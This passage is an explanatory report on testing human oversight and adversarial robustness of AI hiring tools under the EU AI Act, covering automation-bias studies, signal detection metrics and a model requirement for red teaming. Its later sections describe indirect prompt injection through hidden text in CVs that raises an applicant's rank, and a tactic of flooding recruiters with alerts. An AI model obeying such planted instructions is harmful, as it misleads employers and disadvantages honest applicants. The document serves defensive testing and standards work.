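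A standard for recruitment tools could go further and prescribe the measure without setting a required score. Every vendor would report the share of known errors that reach the overseer in time, on a sample with a prescribed mix of applicants. An employer could then compare a tool that scores 95 per cent with one that scores 70, and an authority could ask the weaker vendor why it had accepted a lower score. Somebody would have to pay for the test CVs, keep them secret from developers and replace them regularly, but vendors could share the cost.

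*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) proposes that standards refer to the state of research on automation bias, so that providers must keep up with what is known about its causes and remedies. A provider could then no longer keep defending a screen with studies that later research had overturned. On its own, however, the proposal would require a provider to know the research, but not to show that its own recruiters perform any better. The paper suggests that empirical testing could be the "gold standard", but that legislators and standards bodies are unlikely to prescribe it for every high-risk system because of the cost. The oversight draft has a heading on testing for automation bias, but its effect will depend on whether the final text requires a trial with people or accepts a written assessment.

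## Testing whether overseers catch errors

To find out whether a recruiter would notice that the system had misread a diploma, somebody has to show her faulty rankings and count how many she catches. An inspector cannot learn this by pressing the override button and reading her training certificate.

### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum give examples of checklist questions, such as whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to overtrust AI. In an experiment, the overseer monitors the system for a set time while researchers record whether she detects faulty outputs, intervenes when necessary and corrects bad decisions accurately.

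An auditor can complete a short checklist in an afternoon, but a recruiter who satisfies its item on overtrust by reading one page about automation bias may still approve every shortlist without reading it. The EDPS guidance calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which a checklist doesn't measure.

An experiment can show whether overseers catch errors, but the company needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design it and interpret the results. Findings about nurses in a hospital may not hold for cashiers in a bank. One study will rarely show which kind of explanation helps overseers most, so Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest that the requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Nobody has settled whether the provider must repeat the experiment after each update, or the employer after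 each change of staff.

The obvious compromise is to start with the checklist and add an experiment only if the results are unclear. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. The ranking tool has a stop button and the recruiter has finished her training, so the system meets every item on the checklist and nobody orders the experiment. A better reason to order one would be a sign from actual use, such as a recruiter who has approved every shortlist for a year.

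### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination when AI advises on hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports results from 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

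The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for performance at work. They got 61 sums right on average. Their repayments in a trust game stood in for creditworthiness. Each person received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to repay. The average repayment was 108 points.

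The researchers then trained AI models on these data to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and were about 91 per cent accurate, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair models.

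Between June and August 2023, each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. One group decided alone, a second saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told the third group that the model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid each professional according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

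| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender | Favoured women | No gender bias | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Favoured Germans |

The professionals mostly disregarded the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

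Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. Yet the generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Both findings can be true because each grade moved a choice only slightly, but these small effects all went in the same direction across the more than 5,700 choices the generic group made. A regulator who saw these professionals ignore the AI in almost half their decisions might correctly conclude that they were exercising independent judgement, but could miss that the AI had put women at a disadvantage.

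The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices. Before choosing, 60 per cent said they preferred German applicants, though Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality. The influence was equally strong in all three groups, so the AI neither suppressed nor amplified it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

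The experiment has limits as a model for compliance tests. The professionals compared profiles with six characteristics, not CVs, and earned about €6 in hiring and €4.40 in lending. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for nursing. Participants questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations, according to the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also did not evaluate the models on a separate set of data, so the accuracy figures may be too high. Above all, they measured bias across many choices rather than planting individual mistakes and counting how many each person found.

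### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Other studies find people far more willing to defer to a machine. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, notes that automation bias can lead people to disregard contradictory information even when it is accurate. It cites, for example, a 2020 study of British police, who assumed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it actually did.

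*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that preferred applicants of particular races. Their decisions mirrored the AI's bias, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a report in the human resources publication HRD. Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. Recruiters could take such a test before screening CVs, but a reduction of that size would leave most of the bias in place.

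The most detailed recent figures come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone do not prove that users are inattentive.

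Anthropic therefore planted an error in a coding study for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

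An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had let through. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, so in this test human review added about half a percentage point to the share the software blocked alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click. A more important limitation is that the comparison doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the automated check each refused, since a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands and been useless. These limitations do less to explain the decline during a session, when the testers were in a similar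 position to a recruiter reviewing her two-hundredth application of the day.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. A rejected plan does not necessarily contain an error, but the difference suggests that people pay attention when a bigger decision seems worth their time. This is another argument for having the ranking tool alert the recruiter to a few doubtful applications instead of asking her to approve all 400.

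These results do not contradict the Joint Research Centre's. Its participants made twelve choices with money at stake and nothing else to do, whereas a programmer meets a permission request in the middle of other work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that automation bias has individual, motivational, organisational and contextual causes as well as design ones. The deployer controls many of these causes, so testing the screen under one workload may reveal little about how it performs under another.

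Overseers can also do harm by intervening. Walter distinguishes failing to correct wrong advice from "correcting" advice that was right. A 2022 study of US judges by Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration would have been considerably lower, without reducing public safety, if the judges had followed the recommendations an algorithm gave them.

In a more encouraging field study from 2020, cited by Walter, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that practitioners overruled many erroneous algorithmic recommendations. In a 2022 laboratory experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, explaining a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on their past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, because they never see how the people they rejected would have done in the job. EU Policy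 Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Testers can supply some of these data by seeding errors, because they know the right answers.

### A worked test

Suppose a tester gives the recruiter 1,000 rankings, each consisting of one applicant's file with the tool's score and position. Experts have checked all of them. In 50, the tester has planted a mistake, such as a diploma recorded as a blank field, and the other 950 are sound. The recruiter works through them with these results:

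| | She overrules | She accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded error | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound ranking | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

She caught 30 of the 50 faulty rankings, a hit rate of 60 per cent, and wrongly overruled 95 of the 950 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Of her 125 overrulings, 30 were right, or 24 per cent. The share is low because sound rankings outnumber faulty ones nineteen to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. If only 10 rankings in 1,000 were faulty, the same rates would give 6 hits and 99 false alarms, and fewer than 6 per cent of her overrulings would be right.

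Accuracy alone cannot replace these rates. She decided correctly 885 times, an accuracy of 88.5 per cent, but a colleague who accepted every ranking without reading it would score 95 per cent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often mix up how well a person can tell two situations apart with how readily she says yes.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for studying oversight. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity to errors from her general tendency to overrule, called response bias. In the usual version of the model, when a recruiter reviews an AI system's rankings, each one gives her a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Faulty rankings tend to produce stronger impressions than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. She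 overrules a ranking whenever the impression passes her cut-off. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from the two groups, and her response bias depends on where she sets the cut-off.

If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the tester can calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is zero. For the recruiter, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. Someone who guessed would have a d′ of zero, however often she overruled the system. The colleague who accepts everything has hit and false-alarm rates of zero, so the test cannot measure her sensitivity, meaning how well she could detect errors if she tried.

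The criterion c measures the cut-off and equals minus half the sum of the same two values. Here it is −(0.25 − 1.28) ÷ 2, or about 0.5. Benk (2026) explains that a positive value indicates a conservative strategy, which may delay critical interventions, and a negative value indicates a liberal strategy, in which a person acts on less evidence. In Benk's setting, where analysts confirm suspects, the liberal strategy leads to more false accusations even if accuracy remains high.

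The company can use this distinction to decide what to fix. If d′ is low, the recruiter cannot see the errors and needs better information, more time or training. If d′ is high and she still catches few errors, she sees them and lets them pass, perhaps because her manager dislikes her overruling the system.

Chance also affects the result, because the test included only 50 errors. The standard error of her hit rate is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 0.07. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points either way. The Wilson score method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 46 to 72 per cent. Her true hit rate for such errors could therefore be below half or above two thirds.

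A margin of 5 points would take about 370 seeded errors. At one error in twenty, that means 7,400 rankings, and at three minutes each the recruiter would need 370 hours, compared with 50 for the original test. The tester could save time by planting errors more often, but a recruiter who finds a mistake on every third page will start looking for them, and her results will no longer resemble her everyday work. Spreading the test over ten recruiters is more sensible, and also shows how much they differ. But one person's answers resemble each other, so testing ten people on 500 errors between them gives less information about recruiters in general than testing 500 people on one error each.

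These calculations assume that the tester knows which rankings are wrong. Errors caused by a misread diploma are easy to identify, but unfair rankings are harder because the tester must first choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the tool deducts two points from a parent returning to work because of a three-year career gap. Whether the recruiter should overrule that ranking depends on whether the standard allows employers to value recent experience, so two competent testers could grade the recruiter's decision differently.

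### Where to set the threshold

A regulator that demanded only a minimum hit rate would invite recruiters to overrule everything. A ceiling on false alarms alone would suit those who overrule nothing. A minimum sensitivity avoids both problems but treats very different outcomes as equal. All three recruiters in this table have the same sensitivity of about 1.5:

| Recruiter | Errors caught out of 50 | Sound rankings overruled out of 950 | Share of overrulings that are right |
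|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to overrule | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| The recruiter in the test | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Quick to overrule | 40 | 232 | 15% |

The regulator therefore needs to set at least two thresholds. It might require overseers to catch at least half the seeded errors and overrule at most 15 per cent of the sound rankings. It must also decide whether the measured catch rate or the lower end of its interval has to reach 50 per cent. With a measured rate of 60 per cent, the recruiter passes under the first rule but fails under the second. To pass under the second with 50 errors, she would have had to catch 32.

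Statistics cannot determine how bad each kind of mistake is. The recruiter who is quick to overrule catches 10 more errors than the recruiter in the test, but wrongly overrules 137 more sound rankings. Being quick to overrule is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least about 14 times as bad as overruling a sound ranking. For an insulin dose it probably is, because a missed error can kill, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. In hiring, a missed error may deny a qualified nurse an interview, but a wrong overruling can take the interview from somebody else who deserved it. These mistakes may also fall on different groups, such as nurses with foreign diplomas and nurses with local ones. How to weigh the two mistakes is a political question, which a technical committee answers when it picks the threshold.

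The same calculation can show whether having an overseer helps at all. Without the recruiter, 50 of the 1,000 rankings would be wrong. She corrects 30 of these but wrongly overrules 95 correct rankings, which leaves 115 wrong. She therefore reduces the total harm only if a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a wrong overruling. A provider that reported only her hit rate of 60 per cent would hide the errors she adds.

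### Forced errors and mandatory tests

AESIA's guide to Article 14 recommends a modest version of such a test. The provider may build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before release and in training to see how staff respond. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the other example, an official has to spot an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs.

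Both examples require the person to correct the error as well as detect it, which is wise because, as Walter notes, these are separate skills. But AESIA does not say how many errors to plant, how hard they should be or how many the person must find. A blank diploma field is easy to spot, whereas a nursing degree recorded as a care assistant's certificate looks plausible until somebody opens the original file. A provider could raise its score by planting mostly blank fields, so the results should show what share of each type of error the person found.

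AESIA restricts the mode to test environments with realistic data, since a planted error in live operation could become a real one. But staff then know they are taking a test and will probably read more carefully than usual. The Anthropic study changed only the text on the screen, which suggests a compromise. An employer could insert a few fictitious applicants into a live list and have the tool remove them before any invitation goes out. This would measure the recruiter's performance during normal work. It would also take up some of her time, and if the removal failed, an invented applicant might occupy a real person's interview slot. She should know that such checks take place, but not when.

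Walter wanted to go much further and make tests of oversight compulsory. Walter's brief, published in February 2023 when the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended that the conformity assessment of every high-risk application include a test of whether people can judge the quality of the algorithm's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest tests would compare outcomes under human oversight with outcomes without any intervention. An article in The Parliament Magazine made nearly the same proposal and called for randomised controlled trials. Article 14, as adopted, does not require such tests.

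The two texts differ on what should follow a failed test. Walter's brief concludes that, after a failure, nobody should rely on human oversight and the Act should limit or prohibit it. The article recommends keeping the system out of use in its current form. For the ranking tool, following the brief would remove the ineffective recruiter and leave a fully automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Following the article would protect applicants from the tool but return them to recruiters working unaided, who also make mistakes. A fair test would therefore include a third group that ranks applicants without AI, as the Joint Research Centre's test did.

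Cost is the main objection to compulsory tests, and the burden is greatest for small providers. A trial with ten recruiters at 50 hours each takes 500 working hours, not counting the time needed to prepare the files and analyse the results. A vendor with 500 customers can afford this, but one with five may not be able to. The law could require a full trial only when a provider introduces a new design or makes a change that affects oversight, and leave short forced-error checks to employers. The provider would then have evidence about the design, and the employer would have evidence about its own staff and workload. If recruiters did well in the trial but badly at one employer, the regulator would have a reason to look at that employer's staffing.

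### Usability validation of medical devices

Makers of medical devices already test their products together with the people who use them. A nurse who misreads the display of an infusion pump can give a fatal dose even if the pump works as designed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how to examine this risk. The international standard IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, describes a similar process that starts with identifying how people might misuse a device and ends with evaluating whether they can use it safely.

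The manufacturer first identifies critical tasks, which the FDA's guidance defines as those that could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all. For AESIA's insulin system, one such task would be checking the proposed dose against the blood values. For the ranking tool, the equivalent would be opening an alert and comparing the extracted data with the original CV before any invitations go out.

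People who represent the real users then perform these tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. The FDA recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. The manufacturer's own employees are a poor choice because they know the product too well. Participants should receive only the training that real users would get, and some time should pass before the test so that they can forget some of it. By these standards, a vendor should not test its ranking tool on its own developers or explain where the errors are an hour before the test.

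Fifteen people are enough to discover common problems but not to measure how common they are. If each user has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain mistake, the probability that at least one of 15 makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 per cent. For a mistake that 5 per cent of users make, the probability is 54 per cent. If none of the 15 makes the mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

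The FDA accommodates this by focusing on the causes of errors, and it sets no general percentage of users who must succeed. When a participant makes or narrowly avoids a serious mistake, the manufacturer has to find out why, partly by asking the participant, and decide whether a different design could prevent it. If so, the manufacturer should change the design and test again. If not, it has to justify the remaining risk against the device's benefits. A single failure among 15 participants can therefore lead to a redesign, and user error is not an adequate explanation when the display misled the user.

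This way of treating failures would suit human oversight well. If 4 of 15 recruiters miss the nurse's diploma, the hit rate of 73 per cent does not show why. Examining the four failures might show the vendor that two recruiters never saw the alert, one took the blank field to mean that the nurse had no diploma, and one saw the problem but assumed that she was not allowed to change the score. The first three failures call for a better screen and the fourth for clearer instructions.

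The precedent is weaker for errors that emerge slowly. A simulated session lasts an hour or two, and its tasks usually have a right answer that an observer can recognise immediately. It will not show how a recruiter behaves after six months of mostly correct rankings, or whether she notices that the tool marks down parents across hundreds of vacancies. A vendor could use the 15-person study to find and fix faults in the screen, then run the larger test with seeded errors to measure how often recruiters catch them using the repaired screen. Only repeated checks at the employer's office can show whether recruiters' attention fades over months.

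## What adversarial testing is and how a requirement for it is written

Planted errors show whether the recruiter catches faults in a ranking. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers look for faults in the tool itself by trying to make it fail or cause harm. They act like someone with a motive, such as an applicant who badly wants the job, and they adapt. If the tool ignores a hidden instruction in a CV, they reword, move or translate the instruction and try again.

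### From war games to an executive order

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red teaming" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In US simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency formed red teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired similar groups, then called tiger teams, to attack their networks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military also trained officers to argue against its own plans and assumptions, a kind of red teaming that involves no hacking.

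AI developers took up the term "red teaming" only recently. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has asked outside experts to attack its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that defined AI red teaming as a structured search for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues' working definition still follows it closely.

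The order's definition is broader than a security specialist would expect. It covers misuse, but also discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour, which can do harm without an attacker. In the applicant-ranking tool, hidden text in a CV is an attack, while the penalty for employment gaps is a fault that harms people who are doing nothing unusual. A requirement for adversarial testing has to specify whether it covers both attacks and faults of this kind.

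### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The 200 CVs with foreign nursing diplomas in the tool's acceptance test are a small benchmark. A developer can run a benchmark overnight and compare today's version with last month's, but it contains only the problems its makers thought of. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI has found outside testers particularly valuable where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows what a good one would measure. Testers of GPT-4o's voice functions, for example, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Developers can then write a benchmark that automatically checks later versions for the new fault.

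Penetration testers would check whether an outsider can break into the ranking tool and download other people's CVs or change scores in the database. An applicant who hides an instruction in her CV doesn't need to break in, because she uploads the file through the normal form and the tool reads it as its makers intended. The tool could therefore pass a thorough penetration test and still follow the hidden instruction.

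An auditor compares a company's records and practices with a list of criteria. For the ranking tool, she might check, without attacking the tool herself, that the company ran its planned tests and fixed the problems they revealed.

### One name for very different exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Michael Feffer and colleagues, surveyed research and published red-teaming exercises. The exercises differed in their purpose, what the testers attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what decisions followed. Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, a display of security that provides little protection.

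Majumdar and colleagues also find that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it, work mostly in English, and often know little about law, language or culture. A team that attacked only the ranking tool's language model would miss the software that extracts text from the uploaded file and makes white text on a white page readable. Majumdar and colleagues would extend red teaming to seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the job needs AI at all. At the design stage, it would ask whether users will rely on the system too much and whether the planned oversight is adequate.

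This is sound advice for a company but hard to turn into law. A meeting in which colleagues question each other's assumptions leaves an inspector little to examine beyond the minutes. A narrower exercise, with a defined target and a count of successful attacks, is easier to verify.

A legal duty to "conduct adversarial testing", with no further detail, covers all of these activities. Two employees who typed rude questions into the ranking tool for an afternoon could claim to have fulfilled it, as could a specialist firm that attacked the tool for a month.

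### What a requirement has to settle

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks specifications for top-tier AI security red teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in the field, based on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing and helped to design the interviews. The paper discloses this, but it is still a reason to treat the ranking with some caution.

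A usable requirement must specify the scope, the threat model, the testers' access, their skills and independence, the time and effort, safe containment, the criteria for passing, the reporting, and repair and retesting.

The scope identifies the version, components, languages and kinds of harm that the test covers. The threat model specifies who might attack, by what means and for what purpose, which determines how hard the testers should try. It can be quite exact. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, describes one type of attacker against whom companies should secure their models. This attacker is roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. A nursing applicant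 is a far weaker attacker, but there may be thousands like her, and once a trick has spread on social media, other applicants can use it for free.

Choosing which version of a model to test involves a trade-off. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an early version without safeguards can reveal the model's basic capabilities but does not represent the product that people will use. The released product is fully realistic, but by then users already have it. Testers also need to know how the safeguards work to make up for having less time than real attackers, who can keep trying for months. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

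Independence is hard to define. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. But somebody has to pay the evaluator, and the definition doesn't limit how much of its income can come from one developer. A firm that earns 80 per cent of its income from one developer is more financially dependent on it than a firm that earns 5 per cent.

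Containment keeps the test itself from causing harm. Invented applicants must not take real interview places, and a list of working attacks is dangerous if it leaks. The pass criteria have to define a successful attack before the test begins, because the provider will otherwise be tempted to explain failures away. OpenAI usually has its testers report the input and output, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why, which lets another reader try to repeat the attack.

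The other steps achieve little without the last one. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming performative unless the company tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, repairs the faults and verifies that the repairs cause no new ones. The retest also needs variations on the original attack, because a hurried engineer can block the exact sentence the testers used and leave the weakness in place.

### A requirement for hidden text in CVs

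CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 18282), calls the applicant's trick "indirect prompt injection". An attacker places instructions in data, such as a document, that an AI system later processes as input. A requirement to test the ranking tool for it could read as follows, with hypothetical figures.

1. **Scope.** The testers attack the release version as employers will use it, from the upload page to the recruiter's screen, in all five languages it supports. They look for hidden or disguised text that raises an applicant's rank.
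2. **Threat model.** One attacker is an applicant who copies a trick from the internet. The other is a paid CV-writing service that submits 500 applications and learns which ones lead to interviews.
3. **Access.** For ten days the testers have only what an applicant has. For another ten they also see the scores, the text the tool extracted and a description of its safeguards.
4. **Testers.** Three people do the work. At least two have experience of attacking language models and at least one has worked in recruitment. None is an employee of the provider, and their pay does not depend on the result.
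5. **Effort.** Each tester works for 20 days, which makes 60 in total.
6. **Containment.** The testers use a separate copy of the tool, with invented applicants and no link to live vacancies or outgoing mail. Only named staff may see a working attack before its repair.
7. **Criteria.** The testers prepare 300 pairs of CVs that differ only in the hidden text. The tool fails if more than 3 of the altered CVs score over two points higher than their twins. It also fails if it flags or marks down more than 15 of 300 honest CVs with unusual formatting. Any further attack that works on at least 3 of 10 CVs counts as a fault.
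8. **Report.** For each fault, the testers supply the file, the tool's output, the severity and the steps to repeat the attack. Employers receive a summary.
9. **Repair and retest.** The provider repairs every fault before release, and the testers try new variations on it. The provider repeats the 300 pairs after each change to the file reader, the model or the scoring.

The seventh clause contains two kinds of test. The 300 pairs work like a benchmark and produce a rate that the provider can compare between versions. The search for further attacks has no fixed content, so it can uncover tricks that the people who wrote the pairs did not know. If the clause included only the pairs, the provider would be running a benchmark and calling it red teaming. The pairs are still needed because a team that searched and found nothing could not otherwise show how much it had tried.

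The two-point margin is necessary because a language model may give the same CV slightly different scores on different runs. The testers should measure this variation first and set the margin just above it. They should also report the change in rank, because if 30 applicants lie within two points of tenth place, even a gain below the margin could give somebody an interview that an honest competitor would otherwise have had.

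The honest CVs are included to detect a crude defence, in which the provider rejects every file that contains invisible text. This would stop the tool from rewarding hidden instructions, but it would also reject many scanned CVs, because text-recognition software often adds an invisible layer of text to make them searchable. An applicant who scanned her CV at a library may not know that the layer is there. A rule that the tool must strip invisible text before scoring could leave it with no text to score in her CV.

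The testers can also attack the human oversight. Suppose the tool sends every suspicious CV to the recruiter as an alert, and she and her deputy can deal with 80 alerts before the first invitations go out. If 100 of the 400 applicants have copied the same trick, the recruiters may not get to the alert about the nurse whose diploma the tool could not read. A good team would submit 100 altered CVs at once and check whether the nurse's alert is still handled in time. This test would take little extra work, and it would reveal a problem that neither a test of the model alone nor a trial with seeded errors would find.

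The employment-gap penalty needs its own requirement. The criterion would be the difference in average scores between CVs with and without a gap, because even a half-point bias matters across thousands of applicants.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them, at least before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The maker of the ranking tool must therefore set its own pass mark before testing starts. Because Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, it covers employment gaps as well as hidden text.

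Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists types of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake, but does not explicitly require anyone to test systems by attacking them.

An applicant who hides instructions in her CV is better read as "unauthorised", because the employer authorised her to describe herself, not to instruct the tool. A provider might object that the employer invited her to upload the CV. But the European draft's definition of indirect prompt injection supports the first reading, since it depends on the purpose of the hidden instructions and not on whether the attacker was allowed to submit the document.

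Only Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, explicitly mentions adversarial testing. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Of the nine matters, the article specifies documentation and part of the scope.

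The ranking tool's model supplier is unlikely to have already done the adversarial testing that the tool needs. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* specifies four systemic risks that suppliers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A supplier can test thoroughly for all four without testing the model on a single CV.

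### How the code and the standards fill the gaps

The code adds most of what Article 55 omits. Its signatories must check whether their safeguards hold under adversarial pressure, and their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The code suggests a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as evidence. The teams receive adequate computing power, staff and model access, which can include access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks.

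Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators. They may not store or analyse what these evaluators type without the evaluators' permission, because a company could otherwise train its model on the test.

A company may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that offered evaluators poor terms could still qualify for this exemption. The second case is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks for the dangerous capability, and the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to arise and know of no relevant difference in the model. Benchmark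 scores therefore help determine whether a model gets an outside evaluation, which could find problems that benchmarks miss.

Providers may comply with the Act without following the Code of Practice, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code is still useful for comparing providers that have not signed it. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's provisions on outside evaluators with the practice of eight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

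Europe already has a finished security standard for AI systems in general. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers shall test every system they release as part of a security assessment, and the organisations that run the systems shall test them before deployment. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers should test again after a major update, but these are only recommendations. Developers shall also repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use, a requirement that suits the ranking tool particularly well. Companies that rely on human oversight to reduce a risk shall verify the technical measures behind it, which links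 the two controls.

The ETSI standard sets no minimum test length and no pass mark. It also doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it lists no related EU directive or regulation.

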